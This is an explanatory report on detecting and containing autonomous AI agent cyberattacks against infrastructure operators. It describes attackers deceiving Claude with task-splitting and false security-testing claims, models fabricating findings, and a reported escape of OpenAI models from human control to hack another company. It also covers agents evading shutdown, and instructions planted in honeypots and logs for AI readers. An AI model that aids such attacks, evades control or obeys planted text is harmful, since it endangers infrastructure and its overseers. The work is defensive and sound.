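# Emergency Response to Autonomous AI Cyberattacks and the Sharing of Classified Threat Intelligence with Infrastructure Operators

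## What an autonomous AI cyberattack is and who has to respond

In an autonomous AI cyberattack, AI agents choose and carry out most of the steps without waiting for human instructions. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can run software tools, read the results and decide what to try next. Governments worry most about such attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems, hospitals and banks. The operators of these services, which include private companies and public bodies, have to defend their own networks. Because these attacks move at the speed of software, operators need emergency procedures that staff can carry out without first finding a manager. They also need to know what attacks to expect, which intelligence agencies often know but keep secret.

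The fullest public account of a real case is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its framework, built around Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and assigned them to separate copies of the model. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences.

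Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets, then approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the choice of data to take. In one example Anthropic gives, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, the agents worked through a stolen database for two to six hours, and the person's part took five to twenty minutes. Most of the tools were open-source ones that security testers use every day.

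In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic mapped it, banned accounts as it found them, notified victims "as appropriate" and brought in the authorities. It also reported that the attackers were slowed down because people had to check Claude's results. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, presenting passwords that did not work or "discoveries" that were already public. This has probably become less of an obstacle since. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, point to the open-source project curl. Bug reports invented by AI plagued bug-reporting programmes in 2025, but by 2026 curl was receiving more reports of confirmed vulnerabilities than before AI.

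Security researchers had a point when they complained that outsiders could not check Anthropic's account. Anthropic names no victim, publishes no technical traces that other defenders could search for, and does not explain its grounds for blaming China. It based the figure of 80 to 90% on its own reading of request volumes and timing. The figure measures the share of effort, not of the hard decisions, and it omits anything the group did outside Claude, which Anthropic cannot see. The broad claim has become easier to believe because government testers have since watched newer models do harder things under controlled conditions.

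### Degrees of autonomy

AI cyberattacks vary in how much the AI does on its own. At the low end, a person asks a model to write a script and decides where and when to run it. On 19 August 2026, five US agencies responsible for signals intelligence, civilian cyber defence, criminal investigation, energy and water warned of attackers at this level. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), numbered AA26-231A, concerns programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and production lines. Unidentified attackers were scanning the internet for exposed or outdated controllers and probing them with AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn* (Starks, 2026) listed the targets as water, food, energy,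 chemical, manufacturing and commercial facilities. The agencies added that PLCs from other manufacturers were also being targeted.

The activity was mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*. Siemens told Starks that the attackers were exploiting possible misconfigurations rather than new flaws, and that it had seen no rise in attacks. The agencies recommended conventional defenses: taking the controllers off the internet, installing the patches and monitoring. But they judged that the attackers were preparing "to cause operational effects against critical infrastructure", and many of the exposed operators do not know that their controllers are online. Brian Proctor, who runs a firm that tests industrial systems, told Greig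 (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, that this is because an outside vendor had often made the connection. AI allowed more people to take part in this activity, since someone who could not have written a working script for an industrial controller can now get one quickly.

At the next level, malicious software queries a language model while it runs. Ukraine's computer emergency team documented a case in June 2025. Russian state-sponsored hackers had deployed LAMEHUG, a program that, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe it, used a model to write its attack commands as it ran instead of carrying them ready-made. GTG-1002 went much further, because its agents planned and executed whole stretches of an intrusion between human approvals. Attacks at about this level and above deserve to be called autonomous. An agent beyond this level is given a target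 and a goal and needs no human approval.

AI policy researchers have introduced the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", or HACCAs, for systems at the top of the scale. A HACCA would have to at least match a criminal group of about ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to a million dollars. It would need to break into well-defended networks in many stages and stay there unnoticed. It would also have to operate for weeks or longer without human supervision, obtaining its own computing power and money, coordinating its copies and avoiding shutdown.

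### What the simulated networks have shown

The best evidence on how far current models have advanced comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. It builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks with weaknesses for an attacker to find. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. It has four subnets and about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

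Models improved steadily on this range, then quickly. With a smaller budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came second with two of ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By August, four publicly released closed models had finished the range, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

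That last figure comes from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, was clearly weaker than the American leaders, completing 17 steps on average against 28.5. Yet it finished the range once in ten attempts, about three months after any model had first done so, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot then released the model's weights, TechInformed reports, so anyone with enough hardware can run it privately. Anthropic could close GTG-1002's accounts, but there is no account to close when attackers run a model on their own machines.

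The AI Security Institute concluded from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the range was designed to be solvable and has no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a seven-step simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office-computer part, so the test did not show what it could do with the machinery. A newer version of the model has since solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder.

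Some of those reservations stopped applying on 1 December 2026. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route in. The institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's national cyber defence authority, reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage; its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, at 42.6 hours and $429. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments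 and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the tests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders is the most important limit for anyone designing emergency procedures, because the tests leave open how an agent fares once somebody notices it and fights back. While that question remains open, Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

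### Is 2028 to 2030 still a fair forecast?

The researchers who introduced the term HACCA guessed that such a system might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They measured tasks by how long they take a human, took the length at which a model succeeds half the time, and projected when that length would reach one working month, about 192 hours. On software tasks, the best model of December 2025 managed 6 hours 34 minutes, and that length had been doubling about every seven months, which gives late 2028. On cyber tasks, the length was 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025 and doubled every eight months, which gives the spring of 2030. They called this a naive extrapolation and a suggestive sketch.

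The slower of the two trends is already out of date. The AI Security Institute cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7 in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed above even the revised trend, according to the news site TokenFeed. Using 4.7 months in the same calculation moves the later date from spring 2030 to about spring 2028. The forecasters had also worried that a 50% success rate is too low for a real operation, where one mistake can expose the attacker. All 23 completed runs on Zero Energy succeeded, which removes much of that concern, at least where nobody is monitoring for attacks.

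OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at its launch in November 2026, and Constantin reports that the British institute considers its results consistent with the rating for both Astra models. Both models still have room to improve. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tested the model with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in a suite based on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

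The offensive capabilities in the definition are therefore arriving ahead of schedule, but there is far less evidence that models can sustain their own operations. None of these ranges required a model to pay for its own computers, hide for weeks or survive an attempt to shut it down. However, ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped human control in July 2026 and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A complete HACCA before 2028 looks possible but unproven. Operators face a serious threat even without one, because an agent that can take over a company network overnight is dangerous even if a person pays its expenses.

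### The stages of an intrusion and of the response

Intrusions follow much the same course whether people or AI agents carry them out. The attackers study the target (reconnaissance) and get into one machine (initial access). They arrange to stay there, collect passwords and keys, acquire an administrator's rights (privilege escalation) and spread from machine to machine (lateral movement). Their goal may be to copy data out, encrypt it for ransom or interfere with equipment. In an attack on a water plant or a substation, they often also have to cross from the office network into the industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment.

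Defenders already have little time to respond. The security firm CrowdStrike puts the average time from the first compromised machine to the second at about 48 minutes. Sophos, another security firm, puts the first attempt on the system that manages an organization's accounts at about 11 hours into an attack, and confirmed data theft at about three days. AI agents could shorten all of these times, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues also expect them to greatly shorten the months of research and tool-building now needed before attacking a hardened target. They also expect agents to attack more targets at once. A human crew can manage only a limited number of intrusions at a time and has to choose among targets, while agents could pursue thousands in parallel and tailor the attack to each. Many operators would then need the same outside help in the same week.

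Incident response begins before an attack with preparation, when the operator keeps backups, writes plans and settles who may decide what. Detection is when a person or program notices something wrong, and analysis establishes whether it is an attack and how far it has gone. Containment stops the spread, for instance by isolating a machine or revoking a stolen credential. Eradication removes the attacker's access, and recovery restores services. Afterwards, responders review the incident for lessons. Meanwhile, parties outside the victim's network can attempt disruption, which means taking away the accounts, servers, models or money that the attackers depend on.

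Most of these steps sensibly include a pause for human judgement, since isolating the wrong machine in a hospital or a power station can itself do harm. GTG-1002 also had pauses, but they lasted minutes and came hours apart. If an operator's analysts need a day to agree that an alarm is real, an agent as fast as the one on Zero Energy may already have finished.

### Who responds

The operator responds first, because it owns the machines and only its staff can safely decide what to switch off. A large bank has a security team on duty around the clock, while a small water utility may have nobody whose main job is security. Companies in the same industry share what they see through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). The banking, electricity and water industries each have one.

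In the United States, several federal agencies then have a role. Each sector has an agency with expertise in it: the Department of Energy for power, the Environmental Protection Agency for water, and the Treasury for finance. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, publishes warnings, offers technical help and coordinates across sectors, but it has no general power to order private operators to act during an attack. The FBI investigates, notifies victims and can ask a court for permission to seize servers. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence, so it may learn of an operation by monitoring the attackers before any victim notices.

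Autonomous attacks involve two kinds of company that older response plans hardly considered. An AI provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI can see the requests that reach its models and can cut off the accounts behind them. In the GTG-1002 case, the provider raised the alarm. A cloud provider rents out computers, which may host the victim's systems, the attacker's and the model. Neither necessarily sees the whole attack. In February 2026, researchers uncovered a compromise of Mexican government bodies and water utilities. They found that the attackers had paired OpenAI's models with Claude, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues recount, so each company's records would have held only part of the evidence.

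### Secret and shareable knowledge

The law partly determines what these bodies can tell one another. The US government classifies information as Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Some Top Secret intelligence is further divided into compartments, each with its own access list. To receive classified information, a person needs both a clearance and a need to know that particular matter. A clearance is official permission to see information up to a given level, granted after a background investigation. Most people who run an operator's network don't have one.

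Threat intelligence is often classified more to protect how the government learned of a threat than to hide the threat itself. Classification protects sources and methods, which are the people, accesses and techniques an agency uses to learn things. An internet address may look harmless, but if the NSA could know of it only by reading the attackers' messages, publishing it would alert them that their channel was compromised and that they should change it.

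Threat intelligence comes in two main forms. An indicator is a technical trace, such as an internet address, a domain name or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A firewall can block an indicator within seconds of receiving it, but an attacker can replace it nearly as fast. Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are the attacker's ways of working, such as how a group usually gets in, what it looks for and how it moves. Attackers take longer to change these, but a defender has to understand them and turn them into something a machine can look for. AI agents could make both forms less useful. A conventional worm repeats the same routine on every machine, so one shared signature can stop it everywhere. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to vary their behaviour from target to target, in which case an indicator from one victim may be worthless to the next.

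Unclassified warnings usually carry a marking from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a convention for sharing threat intelligence. TLP:RED restricts a message to its named recipients, AMBER and GREEN allow wider sharing, and CLEAR allows publication. The Siemens advisory is marked TLP:CLEAR, so even a small water utility can read all of it. The advisory does not identify the attackers, and the NSA did not immediately answer when Starks asked who they were.

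## Recognising an autonomous attack and raising the alarm

An emergency procedure needs a signal that an AI agent may be at work in the network, and a rule for when that signal is strong enough to act on. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, as saying that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. A good rule shortens that delay without isolating a hospital's computers over harmless activity, such as an unusually fast backup job.

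### ARTEX

The best public material for such a rule comes from two FBI notices about ARTEX, a free tool that a developer using the name Autumn-27 released in July 2026. Its stated purpose was penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises people to attack its network and report the weaknesses. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026), the user describes a goal in ordinary language and ARTEX turns it into commands that several specialised agents carry out. ARTEX has no model of its own and works with Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Kimi and others. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' copies that researchers examined. They were cheap and showed no visible guardrails when the attacker described the job as a penetration test.

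Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version stayed in circulation. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that 8,427 ARTEX control consoles were visible on the internet between June and late November, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the consoles belong to researchers and legitimate testers. This complicates detection, because ARTEX traffic may come from a criminal or from a testing firm that the operator's own managers hired.

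The known attacks are serious. Vehent (2026) recounts in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches in late September and early October. The attackers found web addresses that returned sensitive data, swapped in other customers' identifiers and repeated the query in bulk. The FBI estimates that they took data on about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike tied ARTEX to a campaign in which Vapor Panda, a China-based group, targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine.

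Microsoft reported that another group, Storm-0940, which it considers aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX after compromising the software supplier ConnectWise. Its agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 ConnectWise customers. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. One version of the FBI's notice describes the 2,250 as systems the attackers could access, but the text in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), from six days later, refers to "attempted sign-ins", which agrees with Microsoft's account.

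People still direct these attacks to some extent. The FBI describes "minimal human interaction" once someone has set the objective, and The Hacker News adds that humans chose the targets and oversaw the runs in the documented campaigns. GTG-1002 worked in roughly this way. A defender watching such an intrusion would see long stretches of activity at machine speed, perhaps with an occasional pause while a person looks at the results.

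### Signs, labels and addresses

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to the whole class of tools. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because an executive order tells US agencies to use that term, as *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains. The notice lists three general signs of an agent: it makes decisions faster than a person, quickly modifies requests that fail, and uses new credentials as it discovers them. ARTEX in particular may produce sudden bursts of traffic, query several application interfaces (APIs) in rapid succession and create accounts within seconds. It may also leave files with numbered names.

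Some ARTEX traffic can be recognised by its user agent, the label a program sends when it contacts a web server. These labels have included "artex-auth-pentest". Attackers can easily change the label, and the FBI warns that some replace it with a copied domain name or with reassuring words such as "authorized" and "security-scan". The attackers probing Siemens controllers similarly disguised their scripts as monitoring tools. Finding the word "artex" is therefore good evidence that someone is using the tool, but not finding it is only weak evidence that no one is. If a label includes a claim of authorisation, operators should call whoever would have authorised the activity.

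The notice also lists 102 internet addresses connected with the attacks, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). The FBI asks organisations to check each address before blocking it, because cloud companies reassign addresses, and one used by an attacker in October may be used by a harmless business in December. An operator that blocks all 102 automatically risks cutting off a supplier. The list is more useful for searching old logs. If one of the addresses contacted an operator's sign-in page during the campaign, the operator has a reason to look closely at what happened next. A match today is weaker evidence of an attack.

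Even an operator that follows all this advice may be unable to prove which tool attacked it. Vehent notes that CrowdStrike identified ARTEX in the Korean cases from configuration files and session histories on the attackers' servers. Victims do not normally have this evidence, so a rule that required such proof would almost never take effect in time.

### Detecting agents by speed and behaviour

The cheapest method uses records that most large operators already keep: sign-ins, web requests, account changes, and commands run on servers. Detection software compares each session with normal activity and produces an alert or a score. It might pick up the kind of activity described in the FBI's November notice. ARTEX agents ran checks lasting less than a second to test what stolen cloud credentials would let them do. They also sent more than 500 requests to guess at web directories, and listed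 over 110,000 entries in Active Directory, Microsoft's register of an organisation's users and machines.

Speed alone shows only that software is at work, since ordinary scripts are fast too. The way an attacker responds to failure is better evidence of an autonomous agent. A simple script repeats a failed request or moves to the next item on its list, while a person needs a minute or so to read the error message and try something else. An agent can send a new request adapted to the error within seconds, and keep doing so for hours. Another sign of an agent is the use of a password on another machine moments after it was found in a file.

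The FBI calls ARTEX's traffic "forensically noisy", so it may well trigger existing alerts, though the attack may finish before anyone can organise a response. The bureau gives no error rates for its signs, so an operator would have to measure them on its own traffic. Zorz writes that these tools trade stealth for speed "for now", and a more patient attacker could reduce the noise by telling the agents to slow down. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect some agents to stay below alert thresholds and blend in with the legitimate AI agents that companies now run.

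Agents can also look for unmonitored systems. In one intrusion the FBI describes, they listed the Windows machines that lacked CrowdStrike's detection software. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) therefore advises organisations to copy their logs to a separate, protected system and to treat disabled security tools as a sign of attack. Vehent recommends combining several signals into a probability estimate, which makes sense because each signal is weak and an attacker would have to suppress all of them.

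### Decoys built for agents

A decoy, or honeypot, is a machine, account or file with no legitimate use. Any contact with it is suspicious, so it can produce far fewer false alarms than a detector that monitors normal traffic. It also records what the visitor does.

A decoy server can help identify AI agents by including a test that only a language model is likely to fail. For *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, set up a fake server that accepted remote logins and hid instructions in the text it sent to visitors. A conventional attack program ignores such instructions and a person finds them odd, but a language model may obey them. Reworr and Volkov then used response times to distinguish agents from people. In about three months, the server recorded roughly 8.1 million attempted attacks and eight potential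 AI agents.

That ratio, about one in a million, dates from well before ARTEX, and the share is surely higher now. It also comes from a server on the open internet, which attracts automated scanners from all over the world. A decoy inside an operator's network would get much less traffic, and any contact would matter more. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want existing honeypot operators to start collecting data on agents and want governments to fund research into better designs. The method fails if the agent never finds the decoy, if it recognises the decoy, or if it has learned to ignore instructions from the systems it attacks. Model developers have good reasons to teach their models to ignore such instructions and are trying hard to do so, so the hidden-instruction test will probably get weaker.

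### Identity credentials for legitimate agents

As companies deploy more of their own AI agents, machine-speed behaviour will become normal on many networks. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that legitimate agents carry a lasting credential that identifies them when they deal with critical infrastructure. The operator's system would verify the credential cryptographically, much as a browser verifies a website's certificate, and log which agent it was and whether the credential was valid. Fast traffic without a valid credential would then stand out.

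Agent identifiers are still a proposal and have no record of catching attackers. They would help mainly by ruling out uninvolved agents, which only works if most of those agents carry them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore want governments to require or reward the use of identifiers, and to agree on compatible standards before companies settle on incompatible ones.

The main weakness of agent identifiers is that they can be stolen. The FBI's December notice warns that attackers are already taking over service accounts and access tokens, the credentials that programs use, because these blend into normal business. Storm-0940, for example, took over ConnectWise's application identities to get into customers' systems. An attacker who steals a legitimate agent's identifier would look more trustworthy than one with no identifier at all. Tokens that expire quickly and permit only one narrow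 task, which the FBI recommends for programs in general, would limit the damage. Operators can still be less suspicious of an agent with a valid identifier, but they should never ignore an alarm because of it.

### Sorting the alerts with AI

More detectors mean more alerts, and an attacker running thousands of agents could trigger more than any team can read. AI triage tools use the surrounding logs and threat intelligence to rank the alerts and explain what each one probably means. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that AI companies develop and test these tools with defenders.

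Measurements so far come mostly from related tasks. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (Sleeba and Nath, 2026) surveys AI systems that support the early response to an incident. In one of them, AutoBnB-RAG, a team of AI agents investigates incidents in an exercise. The agents' success rate rose by 20 to 30 percentage points when they could look up technical web pages or fictional incident reports written by a language model. This is encouraging, but a busy operator's alert queue lacks the correct answer and manageable number of clues that an exercise provides. Sleeba and Nath also warn that language models can confidently give false answers and that slightly rewording a question can change their advice.

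An attacker can also plant instructions to the triage model in the logs, because logs contain text that outsiders choose, such as user agents, file names and failed usernames. A failed username could, for example, contain an instruction to mark the session as an approved test. The FBI says in a notice that an AI tool that reads untrusted material must be unable to change records or system settings without human validation. In the same notice, it asks for core containment steps to run automatically. Operators can meet both demands if they use the model only to rank and explain alerts, and use fixed rules that log entries cannot change to decide when containment starts.

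### Why most alarms are false

Attacks by agents are rare compared with everything else on a network, which limits even a very good detector. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator checks 10,000 sessions a day and one session in a million belongs to an attacking agent. The detector flags 99% of the agents' sessions and only 0.1% of the others. Nobody outside government can work out the real rate of attacking sessions for American operators, and CISA declined even to say how many federal agencies AI tools had affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

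Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(agent | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

The operator gets ten false alarms a day and one real attack every hundred days, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. When the real one comes, staff who have closed all the others as false have good reason to expect that this one is false too.

A second sign helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose ordinary sessions touch a decoy 0.1% of the time and agents do so 99% of the time. If the operator raises the alarm only when both signs appear, the thousand false alarms in a hundred days fall to one. The one real attack still triggers an alarm 98% of the time, so about half of all alarms are now real. In practice the signs are not fully independent. A hired penetration tester running ARTEX would set off both, and a third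 and fourth too. The operator should therefore first check whether anyone has authorised a test, and staff need to be able to find this out at any hour.

The probability also depends on what is happening elsewhere. With the same detector and no second sign, it changes as follows:

| Share of sessions that belong to an attacking agent | Probability that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
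| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

An alarm that would normally be almost certainly false may deserve immediate action if an ISAC has reported that agents are breaking into similar companies that week. Operators should be able to lower their thresholds when such a warning arrives and raise them again afterwards.

Events in November 2026 show how easy it would be to raise a false national alarm. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) describes a Microsoft 365 outage on a Thursday, a nationwide halt to flights on the Friday, when the FBI published its ARTEX notice, and problems at large banks the following Monday. Many people suspected a connection, but no evidence linked the outages to ARTEX, and officials later attributed most of them to technical faults. That same Monday, however, hackers exploited a flaw in Optimizely, a service for improving websites, and injected malicious code into sites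 associated with at least 178 organisations. An alarm triggered by the number of failing services would have gone off for the faults and might have missed the attack, since the affected websites could have kept working.

### An illustrative trigger rule

The following example rule uses the signs above. Each operator would have to set the thresholds from its own logs and rehearse applying them.

| Level | Evidence needed | Who may declare it | What it starts |
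|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected | One sign of an agent, such as failed requests that change within seconds, or a listed address in the logs for the period of the campaign | Detection software or any analyst | Saving logs and memory; asking whether anyone has authorised a test |
| Probable | Two signs of different kinds within an hour, such as machine-speed sign-ins and contact with a decoy, and no authorised test | The analyst on duty, without asking a manager | Pre-authorised containment; a call to the incident lead |
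| Confirmed | Proof of a break-in, plus either a sustained record of machine-speed decisions or a matching report from an AI provider or investigator | The incident lead or a named deputy | The full emergency plan; reports to the ISAC, CISA and the FBI |
| Spreading | Matching methods at two or more organisations, or a break-in at a supplier they share | The sector's ISAC or CISA | Warnings to the sector; lower thresholds at other operators |

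It is important that the analyst on duty can declare a probable attack without waiting for a manager. In the fastest Storm-0940 cases, an hour's debate would have used up more than a third of the time before the attackers had privileged access. CISA similarly advises organisations to designate people who may carry out containment steps that managers have approved and tested beforehand. An analyst who follows the rule and turns out to be wrong must not be punished, or the next analyst will wait for a manager.

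A small water utility may have no analyst on duty at night. It could authorise a contractor that monitors several utilities to declare a probable attack, or let the detection software do so, but only to trigger a few easily reversible steps. Whoever holds this power needs a current list of authorised tests, with the addresses the testers will use and a telephone number that someone answers. Without this list, the penetration testing that the FBI recommends would regularly set off the emergency procedure, or staff would come to assume that every attack was a test.

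Two further provisions would make the rule safer. Any sign that an intruder has reached an industrial control system or gained an administrator's rights should move the case straight to probable, even if nothing suggests an agent. The suspected level should lapse after a fixed time, perhaps four hours, unless someone finds a second sign. Otherwise, ten false alarms a day would soon keep the operator at that level permanently. While an attack is suspected, staff should avoid switching machines off because, as Sleeba and Nath point out, this destroys evidence held in memory.

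The rule is weakest at its top level, because no single operator can see an attack spreading. That level depends on victims reporting quickly and describing agents' behaviour in comparable terms. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an alert standard and exchange for AI providers for this purpose. The rule would also miss a slow, quiet agent that never touches a decoy, which the operator would have to find the same way it would find a careful human intruder.

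### Does it matter whether the attacker is a machine?

A sceptic could say that effort spent recognising agents is misplaced, because a stolen password needs revoking whether a person or a program stole it. CISA supports much of this argument, finding that these tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they target. The NCSC makes the same point in the title of *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Vehent adds that the ARTEX campaigns relied on neither frontier models nor unknown flaws. Conventional defences have also stopped agents. The FBI records that ordinary protective software on the machines blocked several attempts to reach the servers that control a Windows network.

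The objection is right about prevention and the first containment steps. An operator would make a serious mistake if it waited to learn what was attacking before isolating a machine, so under the illustrative rule it doesn't have to answer that question when the intrusion is into a control system. For the same reason, the speed of an attack is a better trigger than the attacker's identity. A human team with good scripts that gains administrator rights in 40 minutes requires the same urgency as an agent that does so.

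Knowing that the attacker is an agent still changes some later decisions. The FBI says that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services, and that AI-enabled attacks quickly chain small misconfigurations together. When defenders close one route, they should expect the agents to be trying several others already, and search the whole network before declaring the attack over. They should also warn other organisations sooner, because the same attackers can pursue many targets at once. Defenders can also contact the AI provider, which may be able to close the account behind the attack, although this would achieve little against an open-weight model on the attackers' own machines, as Vehent points out. An operator can make all of these decisions after containment has begun, so it does not need to be sure in the first hour whether the attacker is an agent.

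## Containing the attack inside an operator's network

Operators that isolate machines as soon as an alarm sounds will sometimes interrupt services unnecessarily, but they will sometimes lose control of their networks while waiting for a person to decide. The better choice depends on how fast the attack is moving, how much disruption the isolation would cause and how long the person would take. Operators can weigh these factors in advance for each step in their emergency plans.

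### How much time an operator has

According to Microsoft, Storm-0940's fastest intrusions gained privileged access in under three hours. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* that Brett Leatherman, the head of FBI Cyber, cited attacks this fast when the bureau launched a defence campaign on 30 November. The operator has even less time to respond, because those hours are counted from when the attackers choose a target, and the first alarm comes later. Jones (2026) writes in *FBI rolls out Countershift program in response to surge in AI-enabled attacks* that tools such as ARTEX have made attacks too fast for most security teams to block.

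Attackers with privileged access may not have done any damage yet, but they are much harder to contain. They can create accounts, switch off security software and sign in to other machines as administrators. Revoking one password might have been enough before they gained this access, but now the operator may have to replace every administrator's credentials and check every machine those credentials could reach.

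According to *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026), isolating a compromised machine, the first containment step, may take a few seconds, while scanning and reconfiguring the affected systems can take around half an hour. If the decision to isolate takes an hour, as in Roth's example, nearly all the delay in isolating the machine comes from deciding. Recovery is far slower. Gao and colleagues cite a 2025 IBM report in which more than 60% of the organisations surveyed took over 100 days to recover from an incident.

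### Lessons from the Slammer worm

Defenders have faced attacks too fast for human decisions before. On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from server to server without human help, spread through a flaw in database software for which Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines in all. It carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone disrupted cash machines and airline flights.

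In the same year, Moore, Shannon and colleagues published *Internet Quarantine*, a study of how quickly defenders would have to block a worm. They simulated a worm modelled on Code Red, which had infected about 360,000 machines in 2001. They compared blacklisting, in which networks refuse traffic from infected addresses, with content filtering, in which networks refuse traffic that matches the worm's signature. Even if every network took part, defenders had to react within about 20 minutes with blacklisting, or two hours with content filtering, to keep infections below 1% of vulnerable machines for a day. Content filtering allowed more time because one signature blocks every copy of the worm, while a blacklist needs a new entry for each infected machine.

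Slammer would have allowed much less time. At its early rate of doubling, it would spread from one machine to 1% of 75,000 in about 80 seconds, which is too little time to convene a meeting. An intrusion run by AI agents takes hours, so people can still make some of the decisions. However, Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to vary their behaviour from target to target, which would leave defenders without a common signature. Defenders would then have to block one account, address or machine at a time, the approach that had the shorter deadline in 2003.

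### When to act before a person decides

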